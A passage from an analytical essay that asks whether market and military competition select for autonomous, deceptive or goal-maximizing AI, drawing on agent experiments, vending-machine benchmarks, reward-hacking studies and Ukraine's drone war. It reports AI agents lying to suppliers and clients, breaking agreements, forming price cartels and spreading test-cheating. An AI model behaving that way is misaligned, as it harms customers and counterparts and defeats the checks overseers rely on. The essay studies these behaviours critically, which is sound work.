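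Accuracy fell in the second market because it is a correlated trait, meaning that selection changes it through its link to another trait that is rewarded. Claude gets more of these problems right when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, so differences in token use account for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy (0.82² = 0.67). This link was already well known, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because of it. A company that selects agents for low cost or high renewal rates could also change traits that nobody has thought to measure.

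A third set of populations, the neutral condition, had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, two random agents left and were replaced by reworded copies of random agents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, but it could also mean that Claude, which did the rewording, tends to make prompts more careful. In the Price equation, that tendency would be part of the second term, which covers changes during copying. About half of the rise in the market that paid for accuracy may therefore not have come from selection. The fall in the token market is stronger evidence of selection, because it occurred despite any such tendency and left accuracy 57 points below the neutral populations.

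No agent in either market could have been trying to make money, because the agents weren't told the payment rule, never saw their balances, and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Claude didn't know the rule either when it reworded the prompts. Yet in the market that paid for accuracy, the average agent went from losing 215 units a round to earning 70, out of a possible 100. This is an example of as-if maximization, or at least of movement toward it.

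Agents in the token market didn't get as close to the maximum. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, but the average agent was still losing 60 units a round.

The successful agents also resemble the bakers who price by habit. If the token market had suddenly replaced its charge for tokens with the fine for wrong answers, an agent with 10% accuracy would have lost about 350 units a round and typically gone bankrupt in the third round. An agent that understood the new rule would have started to show its work. But this experiment could not have favored such an agent, because it gave agents no information about payment that a maximizer could have used.

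### Users who copy successful users

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, modeled markets in which one agent's success depends on what the others do. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant from one of three model families. Each user asked for either a selfish strategy or one that served the group. The models described their strategies in words and then turned them into code, so that hundreds of strategies could play against one another.

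In one of the three games, players can keep one euro or pay it into a common fund, which doubles the money and shares it equally. If *c* of the *n* players contribute, each player gets

2*c*/*n*, plus 1 for anyone who kept the euro.

Everyone ends up with €2 if all contribute and €1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 50 cents of each euro in a group of four, and about 3 cents in a group of 64, so a player always earns more in a single round by keeping the money.

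After each generation of games, every user compared results with one random peer and sometimes copied that peer's model and attitude. Copying was more likely if the peer had earned more, but luck still mattered a lot. Even the largest possible difference in earnings gave only a 73% chance of copying the better user. After 2,000 generations, the populations had settled as follows, where 0% welfare is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% the highest:

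| Game | Groups of 4: users with collective strategies | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: users with collective strategies | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster, if at least half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Small groups help cooperation survive because some of them happen to contain only cooperative assistants. The users of those assistants earn a lot, and other users copy them. If half the population is cooperative, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely cooperative, but a group of 64 almost never will be.

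The "selfish" assistants in this experiment are loyal to their users and do nothing to preserve themselves. They spread because each user gains by having one, although in large groups nearly everyone ends up worse off. The result is evidence that competition can select for AI that harms people collectively, but only indirect evidence for the selfishness claim, because the conflict is between users.

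The simulated users are also unusually free to switch assistants because they have no brand loyalty or switching costs. Their assistants can't communicate or build reputations. Willis and colleagues present the results as showing where competitive pressure leads, not how soon. If users reconsidered their assistant once a week, 2,000 generations would take 38 years.

### Winning over audiences and clients

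Two experiments with language models tested whether competition rewards lying when a buyer can't check what a seller says. Both found more deception after the agents had learned to compete, but neither clearly shows that the deception caused their success.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write pairs of sales pitches for real products. Twenty simulated customers chose between the pitches in each pair, and El and Zou trained the model on the pitch most of them preferred. They did the same with campaign statements and social media posts. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

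Harmful behavior became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and behavior, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. For example, one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although silicone was not in the product description. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts increased the most, by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misleading sales pitches from Llama rose by 14%, from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% while its posts became more popular.

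El and Zou also asked people to compare 925 pairs of product descriptions, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56% of the time. But misleading pitches rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if each additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, that would explain only a small part of the six-point gain. Deception looks more like a correlated trait here, unless the AI judge that counted the misleading claims missed a lot of subtler exaggeration. The link between deception and success is also weaker than the one between tokens and accuracy. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by more than half under the simpler training method, while its success with customers barely changed.

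In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each agent knew its real abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. Another copy of GPT-4o, which could see everything, counted the lies. After one session, each agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

With no guidance about honesty, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns that contained a lie rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more and lied more. Lying was already common before any revision, when 84% to 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. Afterwards, 90% to 98% did. The modest increase in lying is unlikely to explain GPT-5's eightfold increase in wins, so the agents probably also learned to write better bids.

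Agents told to revise their strategy honestly also did well. Gemini won every contract under these instructions, although about 40% of its turns still contained a lie. But deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations. When Ying and colleagues tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Qwen's deceptive strategy won every time and its more honest one won two-thirds of the time.

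Ying and colleagues describe deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once it is common. Their experiment can't establish that, because it had no population in which strategies could spread or disappear, and each agent revised its instructions only once. The agents also knew that their goal was to win and could reason about how to do it, so the experiment tested foresight rather than selection. In addition, no client found out afterwards that the winner couldn't do the job.

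### A year of selling drinks

Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests agents on a longer task with a single explicit objective. In the original version, *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine. This version tested whether models could stay coherent over a long series of simple tasks, and their performance often deteriorated. The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and averages the score over five runs. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

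Some of the highest earners deceive and collude. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record in the solo test with an average final balance of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model invented competing bids to pressure suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), it broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals.

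But it didn't win in the Arena that month. TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for the Chinese model Kimi K3. Sol was no more honest about prices. Reece (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to attract any customer who compared prices.

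Other results from 2026 are mixed. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). That account comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next Claude model joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed no deception that the company could find, but earned less. The deception returned in Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper offer and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Yet Distill Intelligence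 notes that Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench.

So deception is common among high earners, but it does not guarantee high earnings or seem necessary for them. The models also differ in many ways besides honesty, so it is hard to tell how much lying affected their earnings. A better test would run the same model many times, with and without an effective ban on deception.

Even the best scores are far from the maximum. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* puts the human baseline at $63,000, more than five times what Opus 5 earned. Simple rules can also do better than agents that plan. In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines and has to pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five models tested did worse than a fixed inventory rule. If the models and the rule competed for customers, selection would favor the rule over most of the models.

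These tests measure which behavior makes money, but nothing in them copies the richest agent, so they don't measure which behavior spreads. The profitable behavior would spread if developers trained models to score well on tests like these, or if businesses chose models by their scores.

### Cheating without a market

Traits can also spread without a financial incentive. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. He gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so they could pass it only by cheating, and told them not to cheat. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem.

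Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. No agent earned money, went bankrupt or gained customers, so the cheating spread by imitation without market selection.

Acceptance encouraged copying but wasn't essential to it. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat may still help an agent by showing how to pass the test. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbors, with no labels to show what had been accepted. One planted agent cheated every time. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds if honest agents stayed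 silent, but reached only 12% if they warned the others that the test was faulty.

A trait can spread much faster by imitation than by growth in market share. Most of a team can copy a way of cheating in one round, while a rare variant that grows only slightly faster than its rivals needs decades to win half a market.

But cheating that spreads this quickly may not last. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Cheating also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. A developer that chose a model like this would remove much of the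 problem, regardless of what the agents could see.

### What the experiments select for

All of these experiments specify who competes and how success works, so they meet the demand for an explicit model. They differ in how they handle the other five conditions:

| Experiment | Variety | Inheritance | Growth from success | Ranking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic market | Reworded prompts | Copied prompts | Yes | Fixed payment rule | 25 rounds |
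| Imitating users | Three models, two attitudes | Users copy model and attitude | Yes | Depends on the other users | 2,000 generations |
| Audience approval | Two messages at a time | Training on the winner | For messages, not models | Fixed kind of audience | One pass of training |
| Contract bidding | Each agent's own revision | Rewritten instructions | No | Fixed kind of client | One revision |
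| Vending machines | Models from different developers | None | Profits only, no copies | Depends on rivals in the Arena | One simulated year |
| Shared cheating | Honest and cheating code | Imitation of teammates | No | No market ranking | A few rounds |

Harsher competition wouldn't necessarily make up for a missing condition. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents in a simulated world where they had to find food. As the food they needed each turn rose from 2 units to 5, the number of trades rose from about 12 to 29. At 7 units, the number of trades fell to 8, and the game ended after 20 turns because nearly every agent had starved. Pasichnyk ran most settings only once, so the exact pattern could be due to chance, but there is little time for selection when agents die this quickly.

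Where selection operated, it favored whatever the experimenters rewarded, such as correct answers, short answers or a simulated customer's approval. It also changed correlated traits that they had not rewarded. These results support Alchian's prediction about the direction of change, and they are a good reason to worry about what buyers leave out when they measure performance.

None of the experiments shows selection for maximizers. The arithmetic agents had no objective, the simulated users copied attitudes, and the vending agents had an objective but did not reproduce. An experimenter could test the maximizing claim by starting with some agents that keep looking for the best option and others that stop at one that is good enough, charging both for the computing they use, and changing the payment rule several times without warning. If the maximizers displaced the others and kept winning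 on tasks unlike those they had been selected on, that would be direct evidence for the claim.

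## Military competition

Many people find the military version of the competition argument the most persuasive because an army that turns down a useful weapon may lose a war, while a company that turns down a profitable trait may lose customers. The argument starts from three pressures on armed forces: battles move faster than people can decide, jamming cuts the radio links between operators and their machines, and trained operators are scarce. Each is a reason to take people out of the loop, and the conclusion is that a force that keeps them in will lose to one that doesn't. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting decisions".

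When jamming cuts a drone's signal, its pilot can't approve anything, so the drone crashes unless it can continue alone. This differs from the Amdahl's law argument, in which a slow reviewer limits how fast the whole system can work.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Much of the evidence comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. With the guidance systems it describes, a pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and locks the drone onto it, and software steers the last stretch. Portable Russian jammers protect an area of about 200 to 300 meters around valuable equipment. One Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap can lock on from a kilometer away, so the drone no longer needs the pilot's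 signal when it comes within range of the jammer.

The software also helps when nobody is jamming. A pilot's signal can lag by two or three seconds, and in that time a truck driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 meters.

According to CSIS, autonomous guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At 15%, a unit needs nearly seven drones on average to hit one target (1/0.15), and at 75% it needs 1.3. The unit would therefore spend less on drones with autonomous guidance even if each drone cost almost five times as much.

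The real advantage may be smaller, because some of the people CSIS interviewed sell these systems and skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without them. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports an improvement from 30–50% to around 80%, which is closer to a doubling. But even a doubling is much bigger than the 50% advantage per quarter that took a rare variant to half the market in under three years.

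Guidance also makes pilots easier to train, since a soldier can learn to use it in between half an hour and a day, but the pilot still chooses the target. ‘We don’t have infantry’ (Livingstone, 2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. A shortage of infantry isn't necessarily a reason for autonomy, though, because people can operate the machines remotely. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and drones and no infantry.

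Drones can also resist jamming without autonomy, by trailing a fiber-optic cable many kilometers long that carries the pilot's commands. Russia and Ukraine both used such drones in large numbers in 2025, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) puts their share at 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's. By comparison, the 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. AI guidance has since spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and medium-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. KSE Institute (2026) advises investors in Ukrainian drones to prioritize both jam-resistant links and autonomy software.

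Drones that choose their own targets are still rare. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone hit a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Dominican Republic Post's *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, cites a *New York Times* analysis that called this Russia's first recorded use of a fully autonomous attack drone. The drone had a small Nvidia computer in place of the usual antenna, and its makers had probably programmed it to look for propane tanks. Ukraine may have done something similar first. Sizov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a developer's account in *New Scientist* of a trial about two years earlier, in which drones found and attacked targets themselves after losing contact with their operators. Ukraine did not adopt the method widely.

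The evidence is strong that autonomy gives militaries an advantage in the last minute of a drone's flight, but much weaker that it gives them one in deciding what to attack, which people on both sides still mostly do.

### Rare wars and long wars

In peacetime, armed forces grow because governments give them money. On 30 September 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services. *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (Weeks, 2026) quotes his promise of "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" and notes that Congress still has to approve the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials set deadlines two months later. The Pentagon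 wants the command to start by October 2027.

The command is to have its own budget and purchasing authority. Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Intercept, says former defense officials consider the plans ripe for waste, fraud and abuse. If they are right, the command could buy many autonomous weapons that don't work well, and years might pass before a war revealed the problem. The plans are based on foresight in the earlier sense, because American planners have watched Ukraine and expect autonomy to win wars, but no American defeat has selected for it.

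Wars are also poor tests of military doctrine. Suppose a new doctrine raises an army's chance of winning a war against an equal opponent from 50% to 60%. Over five wars, which could take a century, the army still has about a one-in-three chance of losing most of them. Historians would then have to separate the doctrine's effect from those of allies, geography and luck. A drone unit can compare two designs in days. If it flies 1,000 missions with each, and one hits 60% of the time and the other 50%, the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

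Ukraine's government gives military units points for hits they can prove on video, and units can spend the points on more drones, so success lets them grow. This closely resembles the arithmetic market in which successful agents multiplied. It has the same weakness, because units have less reason to care about anything that doesn't earn points.

Successful designs also spread across the front line. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy hardware within weeks, though encrypted software takes much longer. Allies who aren't fighting learn more slowly. The Australian Army Research Centre describes how nations learn from Ukraine as "largely unstructured and fragmented".

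This copying matters more than the elimination of losers. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest has hardly ever eliminated a state since 1945. A defeated country usually keeps an army, and that army copies the winner. Military competition therefore depends on copying even more than market competition does. Armies can copy a cable or a camera more easily than the way a system makes decisions.

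A long war meets the conditions of inheritance, growth, and strength and time much better than peacetime does, but it makes the ranking less stable. According to a Euromaidan Press timeline, soldiers adapted civilian drones in 2022, jamming made them less effective in 2023, Russia introduced fiber-optic drones in 2024, and both sides were racing to build autonomous drones in 2025. Each success gave the enemy a reason to find a countermeasure. A system that could work out new tactics for itself would be valuable in such a war, for the same reason that the calculating baker did best when costs changed.

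However, no such system is available for selection to favor. Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small sets of images so that the models run on cheap chips. Engineers do the adapting by retraining the models when the enemy changes its camouflage. An explicit model of this war would have to include those engineers and the copying between enemies, and it might well predict rapid progress in guidance without any movement toward maximizers.

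### Speed within a mission, obedience outside it

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a fuel depot, and the warring governments agree to a ceasefire while it is in the air. The commander wants a drone that can get past jamming, find the depot and hit it, but also wants to be able to call it back. The commander would be appalled if the drone evaded the recall because the depot was still standing. Armies have always needed soldiers who use initiative in carrying out an order and stop when the order changes.

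One of Ukraine's most widely used guidance systems follows this pattern. It requires a PIN before each mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting. The software takes over only after the pilot confirms the target, and the pilot can make small corrections until impact if the link still works. The system has a lot of autonomy, but only for a few seconds, and it has no objective after that.

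This is good evidence for the autonomy claim, but it may count against the goal claim. A weapon that pursued an open-ended goal would be harder to command, and officers who choose weapons have more reason than most buyers to fear that. Their choices favor weapons that obey them, which protects other people only as far as the officers' orders do.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested which restrictions the Pentagon, the world's largest military buyer, would accept from an AI company. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

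Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to describe what happened next. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

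Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws, and the courts ruled differently. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

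The Pentagon didn't want a supplier to rule out autonomous weapons, which gives the autonomy claim some support. But it was asking for control over Claude, not for a Claude that set its own goals. The appeals court's majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent actions the department considered authorized. A general would object to a weapon with its own aims for the same reason he would object to one that follows its manufacturer's rules, because in both cases he isn't in command of it.

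The case is more worrying for side constraints, which are rules that limit how a system may pursue its goal. A buyer that insists on obedience may select against a model that refuses some orders, even if the refusals protect people. But here one official made a decision that applied to every copy at once, and it wasn't based on results, since nobody had shown that an army using Claude under Anthropic's terms would lose a battle. The decision also put little pressure on Anthropic, because the contract was worth about 1% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, although the ban on contractors' use cost it other business too.

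### When command itself is too slow

The distinction between a mission and the command above it may not last. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defense ministry's AI center, wants a single system that recommends decisions at every level from frontline units to strategic command. In a Reuters interview published by AsiaOne, *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), he forecasts a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the fighting continues. Ukraine keeps a person in the loop for combat decisions, but Tsvok thinks AI could eventually become so much faster than people that involving them would slow decisions down.

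If that happened, the argument about obedience would be much weaker. A system that ran a campaign would have to plan for weeks, hold forces in reserve and replan when the enemy surprised it, as the goal claim predicts. People might keep the formal right to decide but seldom use it. Marina Miron, a defense researcher at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that "under time and pressure, commanders often do as AI suggests."

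Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, worries that opposing autonomous forces could start a "flash war", escalating before anyone understood what was happening. In *Army of None* (2018), he compares this danger to the flash crash of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour as trading programs reacted to one another. No outside authority can halt a war the way a stock exchange can halt trading.

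In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that military spending on AI was too small to fit the usual picture of an arms race. He worried that if both sides speed up, neither gains an advantage and both have less control. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside expect leaders to hand over decisions, including those about retaliation, to AI systems even when they know the danger, because they would rather risk a disaster for everyone than accept their own defeat.

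A small example shows when this reasoning works. Count a defeat as a cost of 1 and an accidental catastrophe as a cost of 10. If neither of two equal rivals automates its command, each has a 50% chance of defeat, so its expected cost is 0.5. Suppose that automating lowers a side's chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, raises its rival's by the same amount, and adds a 1% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. The expected costs are then:

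| | Rival keeps human command | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| You keep human command | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| You automate | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Whatever your rival does, you are better off automating. Your rival is in the same position, so you both end up at 0.7, although you could both have had 0.5.

But if leaders count the catastrophe as more than 20 times as bad as a defeat, the extra 1% risk outweighs the military advantage, and neither side automates even without a treaty. This may be why governments have been far more cautious about automating nuclear weapons than drones. David Hoffman describes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation but built one that left the final step to officers in a bunker. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision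 to use nuclear weapons.

The example also assumes that leaders know the risks. A leader who thinks the chance of an accident is one in 10,000, when it is really one in 100, will automate in either case. Escalation could also start lower down, if an automated air defense shot down the wrong aircraft and the other side's system responded.

### Limits that rivals have accepted

States have sometimes agreed not to use a weapon, so military competition doesn't always spread whatever works. In 1995 members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. In *Army of None*, Scharre finds that such bans tend to succeed when a weapon seems horrible, when it has little military value, and when few countries have to cooperate. Blinding lasers were horrible and not very useful, but autonomous guidance is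 extremely useful and dozens of countries could build it.

In November 2026 the members of the same convention met in Geneva to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted a new law, and seven of them proposed to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes *The Guardian*. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision, and Russia objected. The conference instead told its members to draft an instrument that may not be binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

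After 13 years of discussion, governments will now work on a text, which is some progress but doesn't yet limit competition. California could take Waymo's cars off the freeways against the company's wishes, but nobody has that power over Russia or the United States. The states with the most to give up have to agree. The leading design in the war also changes every year, so two years is a long time.

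A treaty would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it will wait for its pilot before attacking. Ukrainian investigators had an unusually clear clue that the drone in Zaporizhzhia didn't need a pilot, because it had no antenna. Many guided drones have an antenna, and a software update could make them stop waiting for a signal.

Existing limits can also fail under pressure. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty that bans antipersonnel landmines, because they feared Russia. They had followed the ban for years while they felt safe, but now thought they might need the mines.

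Rules against accidental war may be easier to keep, since neither side gains from such a war. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships and aircraft should behave when they met at sea, after several dangerous encounters. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz have proposed a similar agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft. It would let each side predict how the other's machines will react, without requiring either to give up a weapon.

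## From acting alone to maximizing

Companies and armies have given AI systems a lot of freedom to act, but hardly any have asked for a maximizer. Some writers expect competition to produce maximizers anyway. They argue that inconsistent agents lose money to rivals, that rules make winning harder, that long jobs need lasting goals, and that training for high scores produces systems that aim for high scores.

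### Losing money to sharper rivals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known version of the argument about inconsistency. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he imagines an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives in circles, wasting time and energy.

A rival can charge for each leg of the trip. Suppose an AI agent that manages a company's office leases has these preferences and will pay $1,000 for any swap it likes. It starts with a lease in Palo Alto and $10,000, and a broker offers it three swaps:

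| Swap | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Palo Alto lease and $1,000 | San Francisco lease | $9,000 |
| 2 | San Francisco lease and $1,000 | Berkeley lease | $8,000 |
| 3 | Berkeley lease and $1,000 | Palo Alto lease | $7,000 |

The agent preferred what it got in each swap, but it is now back to its old lease with $3,000 less. After seven more swaps it has no money. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump.

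Rivals have an incentive to look for flaws they can exploit, and agents with such flaws lose resources. The last step in the argument is a theorem that grew out of John von Neumann's work on economics in the 1940s. Omohundro takes it to show that an agent with no exploitable flaws must behave as if it gave every outcome a number and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average. If competition removed every exploitable agent, only maximizers would be left.

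But Omohundro didn't think competition alone would get that far. He described a bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a competitor and flew at it for hours every day for a month. The flaw remained because the species hadn't evolved among shiny cars, where birds that ignored bumpers would have left more offspring. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a March 2008 talk, he conceded that economics and evolution "can only put pressures on behaviors which competitors are currently exploiting". He expected AI systems that redesign themselves to go further, by looking for every possible weakness and removing those that don't take too many resources to remove. That would depend on the AI's foresight rather than on market selection, and it requires a system that already pursues its goals strongly enough to rebuild itself around them.

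The flaws that rivals do exploit can be easy to fix. The leasing agent could adopt a rule never to pay for a lease it has already given up. It would then stop in Berkeley after losing $2,000, but it would still have circular preferences.

A similar repair works for an agent whose preferences have gaps. Suppose the agent can't rank a small office downtown against a large one in the suburbs, and still can't when the downtown office is discounted by $500. It might swap the discounted downtown office for the suburban one, and later swap that for the downtown office at full price, which leaves it $500 worse off. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already passed up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Petersen's formal choice rule, which makes such agents invulnerable to money pumps. These agents have no single scale for ranking everything, so they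 are not maximizers.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving like a perfect maximizer can have significant drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. A flaw in an agent's preferences doesn't hurt the agent until someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and can offer the right trades. The agent could put the effort of removing it into something more useful, such as understanding the market. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from lies or threats. In the vending contest, OpenAI's Sol didn't need a flaw in its rivals' preferences to undercut them.

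Company boards show that a successful organization can have circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank the offices as follows:

- Alice: Berkeley, San Francisco, Palo Alto
- Bob: San Francisco, Palo Alto, Berkeley
- Carol: Palo Alto, Berkeley, San Francisco

The board prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are circular, like the leasing agent's, although each director's are consistent. Companies whose boards vote this way still survive in competitive markets, probably because nobody manages to exploit them with a money pump or because voting has other benefits.

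Selection also acts slowly on small losses. If the broker takes $3,000 a year from an agent that manages $1 million, the agent falls behind by 0.3% a year. If it started with half the market, it would take about 1,500 years to fall to 1%. Alchian's standard is relative success, so the agent could even gain ground if its rivals' mistakes cost them more.

The argument is stronger where rivals can test an agent thousands of times a day, as in financial trading. Competition there probably makes agents more consistent in the kinds of trades they usually meet, so in those trades they act as if they were maximizing something. But it doesn't determine what they consistently prefer. A perfectly consistent agent could rank being easy to switch off above everything else, and one that maximized its expected wealth could still go broke by staking everything on each bet.

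### Rules that rivals don't follow

Hendrycks argues that side constraints are a handicap because an agent with weaker constraints has more options and so outperforms one with stronger constraints. An agent that never breaks the law can lose to one that breaks it whenever doing so gives it an advantage. The logic is the same as in Gwern's proof that an agent can always match a tool. If competition removed one rule after another, it would leave agents that do whatever scores highest.

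Penalties can cancel this advantage. Suppose a purchasing agent can save €2,000 a month by ignoring a privacy rule, and the fine is €50,000. Ignoring the rule is profitable only if the monthly chance of a fine is below 4%. At 10%, the agent loses an average of €3,000 a month and does worse than a rival that obeys. Penalties therefore select against recklessness but not against maximizing. A calculating agent could obey while inspectors were active and stop when they left, so it would do at least as well as either of the other two.

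Losing customers' trust is a slower penalty. Suppose an honest sales agent loses 5% of its customers each quarter, while a misleading one loses 10% but earns 10% more from each customer. The misleading agent brings in more money at first, but after two years its revenue is about 29% lower than the honest agent's. A company that compared their revenue after three months would keep the misleading agent.

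The value of being predictable is a more serious problem for Hendrycks's argument. Suppose a supplier ships €10,000 worth of goods each month before receiving payment, and the buyer's agent earns €1,000 on each deal if it pays. An agent that can't cheat would earn €12,000 in a year, while one that can cheat could take a single shipment and disappear. A supplier who can tell them apart will trade only with the agent that can't cheat, so the other earns nothing despite having more options. The inequality in Gwern's proof assumes that an option is worth the same whatever other options the agent has, but here the option to cheat makes honest trade unavailable.

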